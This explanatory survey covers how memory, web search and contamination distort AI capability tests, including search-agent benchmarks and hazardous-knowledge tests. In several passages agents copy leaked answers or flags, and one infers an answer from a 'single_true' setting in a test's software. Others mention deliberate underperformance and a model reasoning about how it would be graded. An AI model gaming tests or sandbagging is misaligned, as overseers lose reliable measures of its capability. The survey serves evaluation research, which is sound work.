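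Rousseau and colleagues counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Their search tool wrote a new page for each query, so they could control how useful the pages were. When every page was irrelevant, the systems based on GPT-5 models mostly said they didn't know or ran out of searches. Search-R1, a small open agent, answered anyway, and its share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. There is no similar breakdown for the larger models in the table, so it is hard to say how much of their drop came from misleading pages and how much from caution.

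A low score with the evidence blocked is weak evidence of what a model has stored. A tester who ran only that condition would have estimated MiniMax M2.5's stored knowledge at 8.0%, although the model answered more than five times as many questions correctly with no tools.

### Where the queries come from

The study behind the table also traced the origin of each query to see how agents use what they know. A query counted as model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if that information first appeared in a search result. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds.

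Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 both relied on guesses to answer the Idaho question, but only Kimi K2.6 kept testing them. According to Liu and colleagues, it worked through candidate states and their capitals, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, and checked each against the clues until it reached Idaho. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, explained away the clues that didn't fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird.

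A high share of model-originated queries is not a fault in itself, because people also search by thinking of candidates and checking them. Model-originated queries also don't always come from memory, since a name that first appears in the agent's reasoning may be one it inferred from pages it had just read.

*LiveBrowseComp* also measures how often agents used supporting evidence once they had found it. The researchers counted evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. Across the four models they report, the rate ranged from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. These low rates may make agents look worse at using evidence than they are, because agents often retrieve material they don't need and have little reason to mention a fact again once they have taken it in. Liu and colleagues found that after an agent first reached a page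 containing the answer, between 57.9% and 74.0% of its later searches added no new evidence.

Liu and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict the high closed-book scores. They ran six agents on the 830 questions with the fixed document collection, and picked out 366 questions on which some agents found a page containing the answer and others didn't. Agents that found such a page were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't, even though three of the six models (GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) have closed-book scores of over 20% in the table above.

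The two findings are more compatible than they first appear. An agent that remembers the answer can search for it by name and is likely to find the page, so its success counts as retrieval. The agents that found no such page were in much the same position as agents with a blocked index, and their 2.2% is close to those agents' low scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate skill at writing queries from "knowledge-informed querying". The comparison does show that agents rarely answer from memory alone after their searches fail.

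### Two models with nearly the same total

MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp without tools and 73.0% with them, a gain of 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools and 69.8% with them, a gain of 49.4 points. (The paper reports 22.5% for DeepSeek without tools in the blocking experiment, a difference too small to matter here.) The two models scored similarly with tools, but MiniMax could reach 61% of that score without searching, compared with 29% for DeepSeek.

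The gain from tools depends partly on how many questions a model couldn't already answer without them, so it is an imperfect measure of how well the model finds and reasons over new information. DeepSeek gained 49.4 points and MiniMax gained 28.5, a difference of 21 points. But DeepSeek had 79.6% of the questions left to gain on, while MiniMax had only 55.5%. As a share of what was available, DeepSeek gained 62% and MiniMax 51%, which reduces the lead to 11 points.

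The subtraction also credits only memory when a model could answer a question either from memory or by searching. Any such question that MiniMax remembers counts toward the 44.5 points, so the 28.5 points are not what it would score if its developer erased everything it had stored about these subjects. If its searches would have found the remembered answers as often as they found the others, it would still score about 51%, and the erasure would take away far fewer than 44.5 points.

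An agent can also answer a question correctly closed-book and then get it wrong after reading a misleading page, and overall scores don't show these losses. If that happened on 5% of the questions, tools must have helped MiniMax solve 33.5% that it couldn't solve before, because the 28.5-point gain is what remains after subtracting the losses. Only results for each question, with and without tools, would show this.

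The estimate of 51% could also be too high, because memory helps an agent search. The best evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, whose paired sets of documents describe the same facts, one with real names and the other with invented ones. Their "knowledge advantage" is the score with real names minus the score with invented ones. On questions that link several facts, the advantage was about 20 points when models answered closed-book. Letting models search once before answering widened it by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a single search helped more when the model already knew something about the subject. Letting them alternate between searching and reasoning narrowed the advantage but didn't eliminate it.

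When Gu and colleagues instead gave the models the right pages mixed with some irrelevant ones, the models did as well with invented names as with real ones, and sometimes better. This suggests that stored knowledge had helped them more with finding the pages than with reading them. Some of that knowledge may have been the search tool's, because the tool used a language model to index the documents and found fewer of the right ones when the names were invented. In a separate task, agents had to follow links from one page to another. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, 48% of its steps mentioned something that had not appeared on any page so far. For example, one agent heading for a page about Brussels reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to Belgian geography.

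The gain from search tools also depends on which tool the model uses. With an older keyword-based search method, GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% of the questions in the test by Chen and colleagues. With a modern method that matches texts by meaning, it answered 35.42%, and when the researchers gave it all the supporting documents, it answered 93.49%. Qwen3-32B went from 10.36% with the modern search method to 83.25% with the documents supplied. Both models could reason over the evidence well enough to answer most of the questions, but they had trouble finding it.

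Finally, the two closed-book scores may not be comparable. The researchers switched off DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning for that test but left MiniMax's uncontrolled. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning can help models recall even simple facts, so DeepSeek may have stored more facts than its 20.4% score reflects. If so, part of its 49.4-point gain came from memory that the closed-book test missed.

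### Questions about the last 90 days

The effect of memory is hard to subtract, so some researchers try to exclude it from the start. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 new questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set. The facts come from sources such as earthquake records, film and sports databases, and lists of software vulnerabilities, and the researchers left out events that made global headlines. Human checkers discarded a question if it could be answered from older pages alone, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

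All eleven models scored below 2% on these questions closed-book. With tools, their average accuracy over four tries ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. By this measure, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were only one point apart on BrowseComp (60.4% and 61.4%), but they were ten points apart on these questions (28.0% and 38.3%), where they could not answer from memory.

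The paper attributes the general drop in scores to the loss of memory. If that were the whole explanation, models that had stored more should have lost more. MiniMax had nearly twice GLM 5.1's closed-book score on BrowseComp, but it lost 32.4 points on the new questions and GLM 5.1 lost 34.1. Another possible cause is that recent and obscure pages are harder to find with the one search service the agents used. However, the researchers also had a separate group of people try both sets, and the group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This is good evidence that the new set is no harder for people, though agents may find different things difficult.

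The paper's summary gives the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the results for individual models vary more, from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0. The older benchmark, BrowseComp, is still a fair guide to how the models rank. Its rank correlation with the new questions was 0.74 (where 1 means an identical order), while its correlation with its Chinese counterpart was 0.87.

A closed-book score near zero shows that a model can't answer the questions from memory alone, but memory may still help it search. One of the new questions asks for a piece of software affected by a vulnerability. Its clues mention a Canadian company named after a nest-building bird, a total solar eclipse in North America, and an agency whose acronym is also an English question word. A model that recognises the World Health Organization and remembers the date of the eclipse has less to look up, even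 if it has never heard of the vulnerability.

Questions about recent facts also become ordinary closed-book questions once developers train new models on later text, so someone has to keep writing new ones. Paying people to write and check them is expensive. Wang and colleagues automated the work for their set of 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, whose answers depend on information from 2026. Building the set still took about 40,000 hours of processor time, and they plan to refresh it only once a year, dropping any question that most leading models can answer without tools.

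Their set excludes memory less completely. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8, the best model they tested, still scored 9.0% on the English questions and 14.0% on the Chinese ones. With tools, it scored 46.2% and 38.3%. The scores with tools also depended on a limit of 40 tool calls per question. At its maximum reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit less often and scored 34.5%. A poor result on fresh questions can therefore reflect the tool-call limit as well as the agent's ability.

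### Invented worlds

Another way to exclude memory is to ask about things that don't exist. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (March 2026) had GPT-5 write four small imitation internets, with 15,476 articles across 77 websites, in which all the people, laws and studies are fictional. They then asked GPT-5 each question four times without tools and dropped any it answered correctly at least twice, which left 587 questions. This step matters because a model can sometimes guess a plausible answer even about an invented world.

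The invented worlds also let Shah and Ozgur control what an agent found. In half the runs, they placed one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. All the truthful articles were still available, and the agent could use its tools for up to 100 rounds. One question asks for the maximum penalty per violation of a fictional law on AI agents. At least four independent articles give it as $2.5 million. The planted article says $8.7 million, cites a made-up study, and calls the true figure a common mistake.

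| Model | Accuracy without the planted article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The agents searched only slightly more when the planted article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with the article and 6.45 without it. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the article, and gave its false figure with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false figure. People using the same search tool on 50 of the questions scored 98% without the planted article and 93% with it, so the correct answers could still be found. Both the people and the agents were warned about unreliable sources, but only the people were told that the world was synthetic. All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder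 to fool.

Memory can't explain these failures, since the models had nothing stored about the fictional law and so faced no knowledge conflict. The results also help explain the low scores with a blocked index. If one misleading page can lower GPT-5's score by 47 points while the correct information is still available, dozens of near misses could lower scores a lot once that information is gone.

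Invented worlds don't go stale as recent facts do, because researchers can generate a new one whenever they need it. Researchers also know the right answer to every question. But invented worlds are less realistic. Shah and Ozgur note that their articles may be more uniform in style than the real web. They have not released the full collection, because others could use the method that produced it to mass-produce misinformation.

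An agent in an invented world also can't use its memory to reject false pages. On a familiar subject it might recognize that a page is wrong, as GPT-5-mini seems to have done on HotpotQA when every page was false. An agent fooled by one planted article about a fictional law might therefore not be fooled by a similar article about a real one. Conversely, an agent that scores well on subjects it knows may do much worse on a subject it has no memory of. A tester can measure both situations, and see how much the model's memory contributed, by running the same task with real and with invented names, as Gu and colleagues did.

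## What does a score on a hazardous-knowledge test measure?

In most public tests of hazardous knowledge, a model answers questions, usually without tools, and gets a mark for each correct answer. Few of these tests use invented names or withheld pages to separate memory from reading. The mark can reflect recalled facts, reasoning about details in the question, or skill at taking tests, and the mix differs across the main tests.

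### Tests of facts

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing questions about the most dangerous material would help attackers, so Li, Pan and colleagues had experts write questions about knowledge that leads up to that material, is closely related to it or forms one part of it (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). Their paper describes 4,157 questions, but the released set is smaller. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

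Li and colleagues meant WMDP to measure knowledge. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks what it would need to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a sequence of steps. But they also wanted to test reasoning, so 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions in the version their paper describes involve reviewing code or taking apart network data. A model can answer some of these by reading the question carefully, so its score doesn't measure recall alone.

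To check the proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Two open models did about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so WMDP scores seem to track knowledge of more sensitive material. The check can't show how the models reached their answers, because both sets have the same format and a guessing trick that works on one would probably work on the other.

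### Tests of troubleshooting and unwritten know-how

The Virology Capabilities Test covers experiments that go wrong. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The version in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has 350 questions, and 36 virology experts averaged 22.1% on the test. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the questions cover methods that someone could misuse but leave out explicitly hazardous material.

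This scoring rule makes lucky guesses rare. Four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow 1,023, so a blind guess has at most a 1 in 15 chance. The rule also makes scores look low. A model that judges each of seven statements correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets the whole question right 48% of the time (0.9⁷). By the same arithmetic, the experts' 22.1% would mean judging about 81% of the statements correctly. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes biology questions in both formats. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% when exactly one option was right and 42.2% when several could be, although the two sets contained different questions.

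The virology questions are meant to test practical skill more than textbook facts. A model could still answer one by remembering a well-known fault or by working out the fault from the details. Meta's report lists the test under knowledge in its overview but discusses it under experimental design, and both labels fit. OpenAI and Reflection AI each report a single score for the whole test, which doesn't separate recall from reasoning.

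ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find faults in written laboratory procedures. It belongs to LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of biology research tasks that also covers searching the literature, reading figures and handling DNA sequences. The question writers took published procedures, changed or left out a step, and described the bad result. The model has to say what to fix. Because the procedure is in the question, ProtocolQA is partly a test of reading. But a model that remembers the published version could find the error by comparing the two, without understanding why the step matters. Memory would help the model here, whereas with the altered Tarnwick page it led away from the answer in the text.

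Some related tests make that shortcut less useful. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, ProtocolQA2, which includes some unpublished procedures that a model is unlikely to have memorised. Comparing scores on the published and unpublished procedures would help show how much memory contributes. BioLP-Bench, which Meta also used, mixes the serious mistake with harmless changes, so a model has to identify which change would ruin the experiment. The best of four open models, gpt-oss-120b, did this 25.0% of the time.

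OpenAI has two further tests of tacit knowledge. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two examples of such knowledge: skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging the timing of a reaction by eye, and parts of a procedure that nobody wrote down. A written test can only really test the second. OpenAI's first test is a set of 60 multiple-choice questions that it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. To answer some of them, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Others have answers that supposedly only people who have tried the procedure would know. The second test, TroubleshootingBench, requires written answers in which the model must find and fix real errors in expert-written procedures that depend on tacit knowledge.

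A model could have memorised these answers only if someone had written them down. OpenAI has not published the 60 questions, which makes a direct leak unlikely, but the same tips may appear elsewhere in the training text. A model might also work out the answers from general biology, or guess from the options. OpenAI measured an expert baseline of 80%, taking the most common expert response to each question as the experts' answer. This shows that experts can answer most of the questions, but not that the answers are unavailable to anyone else.

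### When the options give the answer away

In the Tarnwick example, a model with no information about the museum could pick 1964 because the other years were implausible. A model can guess the answers to many of WMDP's biology questions in a similar way. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. It also found that three open models scored between 50.1% and 54.7% when given the options without the questions.

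Their first fix was to drop the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, which left 868. This works well for those three models, whose published scores imply that they would get between 27% and 34% of the remaining questions right from the options alone, not far above chance. A newer model might notice cues that these three missed.

The repair probably also discards some questions that measure knowledge. The options are often statements about biology, and a model with knowledge of the subject may identify the true one without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues' ordinary model scored 73.3% on the 405 dropped questions and 43.2% on the rest. A similar model, trained without documents on hazardous biology, scored 49.1% and 34.7%. Removing those documents therefore lowered the score by 24 points on the dropped questions and by less than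 9 on the others. It should have made little difference to the dropped questions if answering them depended only on superficial cues such as the length of the options.

The second repair hides the options. The tester gives the model only the question, then calculates how likely the model would be to continue with each of the four answers. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each one. For a question q and an answer made of tokens a₁ to aₙ, the score is the average log probability:

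score = (1/n) × [log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n stops the method from favouring short answers. If every token has a probability of 1/2, a four-token answer has a probability of 1/16 and an eight-token answer 1/256, but their average log probabilities are equal. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above", and kept 1,076.

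Hiding the options prevents the model from comparing them, but a model that knows a fact may still assign a low probability to the question writer's wording. Because the model can't reason before its answer is scored, the method comes closer to measuring recall and may understate what a reasoning model could do. Testers also need access to the model's probabilities, which is easiest with open-weight models.

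A simpler remedy is to require a written answer. Laurent and colleagues call multiple choice a concession that made LAB-Bench easier to grade, and most questions in its successor have no answer options. OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers. OpenAI's 60 tacit-knowledge questions still have four options each, so testing models on the options alone, without the questions, would be a useful check.

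### Why a wrong answer does not prove ignorance

A model can get the same score of zero on a question whether it lacks the knowledge, refuses to answer, responds badly to the way the tester asked, or underperforms on purpose.

The effect of refusals on a score depends on how the tester marks them. World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test with written answers, is meant to cover knowledge that few specialists have. Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam scored 37.9% on it and refused 4.9% of the time. Leaving out the refusals raises the score to 39.8%, but then different models may be marked on different questions. Counting every refusal as correct would raise it to 42.8%, the most Beam could have scored if it had answered everything. OpenAI reports both the original score and this kind of upper limit for its tacit-knowledge test. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Reflection AI marked refusals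 as wrong and did not count them separately.

Some refusals are hard to spot. In a set of hacking challenges, for example, Meta saw gpt-oss-120b describe a general strategy without carrying it out. Meta thinks this may help explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges.

A helpful-only version of a model avoids most of this problem. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and often add separate filters that block questions or answers. Switching off the filters alone is not enough, because the model may still decline. A helpful-only version has no filters and does not show the trained habit of refusing. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which calls such versions "railfree", describes a task about the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol intended for launch refused the task even with OpenAI's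 filters off, while the railfree version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded.

Outside testers usually depend on the developer for a helpful-only version of a model. If the model is open-weight, they could retrain it themselves so that it stops refusing. Meta did not do this in its tests and says a fuller evaluation would.

Poor prompting can also hide knowledge. Meta tried several system prompts (standing instructions placed before the question) and found that its own model did best on the written biology and chemistry tests without one. Sometimes only the format of the answer is wrong. Reflection AI's instructions used a dollar sign to show where the chosen letters should go, and some models copied the sign into their answers. The marking software treated those answers as missing until the company had it remove the sign first. Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions could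 also lower a score. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training two of their models on nearly 99,000 ordinary multiple-choice documents, which raised scores on the 868 questions by only about two points.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. OpenAI reports that, on a set of evaluation tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Testers can also look for knowledge inside the network. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of models that had undergone unlearning, to see whether it could pick out the right answers that the models no longer gave. It did only slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that the knowledge was gone, but a model could still store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

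### Where models stand in 2026

The table gives scores from three reports published in 2026. The GPT-5.6 results, from OpenAI, are the best of the three models in that family. The GLM-5.2 result, from Reflection AI, is the best of 13 open-weight models. The Llama 4 Maverick result, from Meta, is the best of only four open models, all older.

| Test | Expert score | Model score |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Not given | 86.4% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
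| Virology Capabilities Test, 350 questions | 22.1% (average) | 55.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, July 2026 edition, text only | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% (80th percentile) | 43.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| OpenAI tacit-knowledge questions | 80% (most common answers) | 84.1% (GPT-5.6 Terra, refusals counted as correct) |

The two virology results don't show that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, has overtaken GPT-5.6 Sol. Reflection AI used only the 107 questions that need no image, out of 279 in the July 2026 edition. SecureBio's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced a score of about 54%, close to OpenAI's result.

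The tacit-knowledge result is less impressive than it looks. The margin over the experts is two or three questions out of 60, and it depends on counting refusals as correct. OpenAI doesn't rely on this test alone. It says the GPT-5.6 family passed the thresholds on three of its four tests of whether a model can help novices, all but ProtocolQA. At least one of the models must therefore also have passed the threshold on TroubleshootingBench.

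GPT-5.6 Sol was well above the average expert in virology but below the 80th percentile of experts on ProtocolQA. The different baselines explain part of this difference, and the need for written answers may also contribute. Tools can help with this kind of task. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports 63.2% on the newer ProtocolQA2 for its system, ProtoPilot, compared with 62.0% for Gemini 3 Pro with tools. Those scores aren't comparable with the 43.5% in the table because the questions and test conditions differ.

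Several of these tests are at or near saturation, meaning that most strong models score too high for the results to show which is better. OpenAI says that two of the three tests its models passed may be saturated. One is the tacit-knowledge set, on which even the best GPT-5.6 model scored below the older GPT-5.5. Laurent and colleagues say the same of parts of LAB-Bench, and the models they tested scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new version. A test can also stop being informative well below 100%. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, all 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI compared beat the expert reference of 31%, and the top five scored 60% to 61%.

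World-Class Biology still separates the strongest models. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. But Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, so comparing it with experts is no longer very useful for measuring how capable it is.

A model that ranks high on these tests may not rank high on longer tasks. Beam came first of the 13 models on the pathogen test and tied for third in virology, but it came eleventh on both tests in which models used software to plan work with DNA sequences. Each of those two tests had only ten tasks. On one of them, Beam solved every task at least once in three attempts, so its weakness there was inconsistency more than missing knowledge. A test made of separate questions is poorly suited to revealing that inconsistency.

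## How do developers test models that can search the web?

A model with a web browser can look up facts that it never stored, but it may also find the answers to the test it is taking. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025), the company's report on how it tested the model, discusses this problem in detail. Deep research, an agent built on an early version of o3, searches and reads in many steps before answering.

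OpenAI designed many of its dangerous capability evaluations to test whether a model can reason or solve problems. An agent that finds a published solution gets credit without doing either, and OpenAI calls such a result contaminated. Developers can keep test questions out of the training data, but that doesn't stop a model with a browser from finding an answer key, a marking guide or a forum thread with hints.

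OpenAI's main example is capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and recovers a hidden string of text, called the flag. People who have solved a challenge often publish a write-up, and some write-ups include the flag. A model that copies the flag from a write-up has clearly bypassed the test, but it is harder to classify a model that comes across part of a write-up or the challenge's source code. OpenAI doesn't count reading a write-up of a different challenge as contamination.

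### Scores with and without a browser

OpenAI tested its deep research model on more than 100 public hacking challenges, with and without browsing, after checking that all of them could be solved offline. A challenge counted as solved if any of 12 tries succeeded (pass@12). OpenAI also gave the model several biology tests with and without browsing.

| Test | Are the questions public? | Without browsing | With browsing |
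|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, high-school level | Yes | 82% | 92% |
| Hacking, collegiate level | Yes | 55% | 91% |
| Hacking, professional level | Yes | 47% | 70% |
| WMDP, biology | Yes | 87% | 90% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Adapted from a public set | 27% | 28% |
| Tacit-knowledge questions | No | 68% | 72% |

(The card lists the two tacit-knowledge scores in the opposite order, but it also reports a 4-point gain from browsing.)

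Browsing raised the hacking scores a lot, by 36 points at the collegiate level. When OpenAI examined the attempts, it found many in which the model had come across crucial steps, or the whole flag, in a write-up of the same challenge. It removed those attempts and recalculated the scores as the success rate of a single try, since some challenges no longer had 12 valid attempts. The rate fell from 62.9% to 59.1% at the high-school level, from 56.8% to 39% at the collegiate level, and from 29.6% to 17.7% at the professional level. The recalculated scores were within the margin of error of those without browsing. OpenAI concluded that the gain came mainly from contamination, and that browsing might not meaningfully improve the model's hacking ability.

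Removing attempts can introduce its own bias. The remaining attempts will include too many easy challenges if the model looks for write-ups mostly when it is stuck, or too many hard ones if write-ups are easiest to find for old and simple challenges. The runs without browsing have neither problem, and their scores agree with the filtered scores, which is good evidence for OpenAI's conclusion.

Allowing 12 tries also makes contamination look more important, because a rare leak can produce a large gain in pass@12. If a model had a 10% chance of finding the write-up on each try, and the tries were independent, it would have a 72% chance of finding it at least once in 12 tries (1 − 0.9¹²).

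None of this affected OpenAI's risk rating, because the model stayed below the company's "high" threshold for cybersecurity even with the contaminated attempts included. An inflated score is enough for a decision if it still falls below the threshold.

The biology scores in the table rose by only 1 to 4 points. OpenAI takes the small difference on ProtocolQA as a sign that contamination had little effect there. That inference is reasonable for answers found during the test, but it doesn't rule out answers the model had already memorised, because browsing would add little to those. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, deep research scored 68% both with and without browsing, and OpenAI still regards the set as contaminated.

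Browsing helped more on some other biology tests. OpenAI says it improved performance on SecureBio's virology test. Because the questions had never been published, OpenAI attributes the improvement to useful information the model found online. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, that the company's earlier work had shown browsing to improve biological risk scores "substantially". The gains of 1 to 4 points in the table hardly fit that description, so the larger gains probably came from tests such as the virology questions.

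### Blocked sites, classifiers and unpublished tests

For tests whose answers may be online, OpenAI proposed blocking the sites that contain the answers and building classifiers to estimate how much contamination remained. It also proposed writing new tests that it would never publish and using them as the most trustworthy measure.

Wallace and colleagues describe a thorough way to block solutions. They had o3 search the web several times for sites with write-ups or source code for their hacking challenges, and blocked every site it found. They also blocked any page containing the correct flag or the name of the challenge, except for a few names that were ordinary cybersecurity terms. They then saw no cases of cheating. Browsing was also of little use with the solutions blocked. A version of gpt-oss adapted for these challenges didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up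 something helpful only 4% of the time. This agrees with OpenAI's conclusion about deep research, although both results come from the same company and similar challenges.

The same study found that the two main reasons for higher scores in biology were browsing and the adapted model no longer refusing to answer. Browsing may help more in biology because the questions more often depend on published facts, while a hacking challenge depends on what the model does with the system it is attacking. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the hacking failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early.

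A blocklist covers only the sources that developers have found. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) corrected a published score for a version of o3 without refusals, which had scored 43% on ProtocolQA with browsing. The score fell after "further decontamination efforts". A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on the same test. Compared with o3's uncorrected score, that result would suggest that models had barely improved at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

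Developers don't need a blocklist if the test material is unpublished. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had scientists write down procedures they had used in their laboratories. If a procedure came from a publication, the scientist had to change at least several steps. An agent can still look up background information, but it won't find the exact procedure or the answer.

However, a test can also leak its answers through its own software, which disconnecting the model from the internet does not prevent. In one protein test, a model had to pick out the working designs from a set of five, without being told how many there were. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some early versions of the model worked out that there was only one because the name of a setting in the test's software contained the words "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

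### Three levels of search-time contamination

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, published in June 2026, tried to measure how often agents find test material and how much it helps them. They divide contamination into three levels:

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include links that reveal the test, such as the name of its dataset. The agent may not have opened any of them.
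- Question-context leakage: the agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question, or the passage from which someone wrote it, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: the page contains both the question and the correct answer.

They detected the first level by matching web addresses against known patterns, and the second by measuring the longest stretch of text that a page shared with the question. For the third, they used another language model to judge whether the page gave the answer. On one set of questions that people also checked, this model identified 83.3% of the leaks and produced no false positives, so the counts are probably a little low.

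The main experiments tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, on six sets of medical questions. In one example, the agent found the answer on the homework site Chegg, dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer. How often agents found answers depended strongly on the set. For MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found explicit answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, nearly a quarter. For MedXpertQA, a newer and harder set, it found answers to 23 of 2,450 questions.

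Explicit answers clearly helped. On MedMCQA, the agent's working answer was right 19.25% of the time before it found the answer page and 79.45% of the time one step later. (A step without a working answer counted as wrong, which makes the first number look worse.) Wang and colleagues also used a method from medical statistics, usually applied to survival times, to estimate how each type of leak changes an agent's chance of reaching the right answer:

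h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

Here h(t) is the chance that the agent reaches the right answer at step t if it hasn't done so before, and h₀(t) is the same chance with no leaks. Each x stands for one type of leak, and changes from 0 to 1 when that leak occurs. The leak multiplies the chance by exp(β). For explicit answers, this factor ranged from 2.20 to 8.92 across the six sets, although the highest value is very uncertain because it rests on only three questions. For metadata, it was below 1 on five sets. A link to a dataset doesn't help an agent answer, and agents may come across such links mostly on questions they find difficult.

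The paper's headline result is that contamination can raise scores by up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set covering many subjects. That figure matches the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no benchmark link appeared. But most of the questions with a link exposed only the link. The agent found explicit answers to only three questions and got all three right. Leaving those three out lowers the overall score to 23.3%, a fall of 1.5 points. A similar calculation for MedMCQA, the most exposed set, gives a fall of about 2.6 points. Both calculations, like the paper's own comparisons, assume that the leaked questions were otherwise about as hard as the rest.

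These drops are much smaller than the total gain from search. Web search raised the agent's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%, and its score on the 149 hard questions from 15.4% to 24.8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from ordinary information. OpenAI found the opposite on hacking challenges. A capable model may already know the answer to a medical exam question, but it is very unlikely to guess a flag, which is easy to copy.

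How often an agent finds answers online is a poor guide to how much they raise its score. In a test on 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer 60% of the time. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so those pages can have raised its score by at most 2 points. Some of its answers without search may have come from copies of the exam questions in its training data, which turning off search wouldn't reveal.

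Wang and colleagues recommend testing models with a closed collection of documents, publishing search histories, and restricting access to test questions. They looked only at medical benchmarks, so their figures may not apply to tests of hazardous knowledge, many of which have never been published.

### When is a looked-up answer part of the capability?

Suppose a test asks when the Tarnwick Lock Museum opened. An agent might find the year, 1964, on the museum's history page or in an answer key that someone posted online. The agent gets the same mark either way, but the history page would exist even if nobody had written the test, and it is useful to anyone curious about the museum, while the answer key is useful only for passing the test.

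Most write-ups of hacking challenges are much like an answer key. OpenAI removed the attempts that relied on them because the information "would not be available for novel challenges that are not published online". Copying a flag from a write-up doesn't show whether a model can break into a system that nobody has broken into before.

ProtocolQA is harder to classify, because the correct versions of its altered procedures were online before the test existed. Wallace and colleagues blocked protocols.io, a public site for such procedures, to stop models from cheating. Blocking the site makes sense if the test is meant to measure skill at finding faults. But a person who has copied a common procedure wrongly can find the original and compare the two, which the blocked agent could not do. If the aim is to estimate how much a search agent could help that person, the block removes a real source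 of help.

The second level of contamination raises the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues count the article a question is based on as contamination at this level, because it can give the agent a shortcut. But a doctor with the same question would want the agent to find that article.

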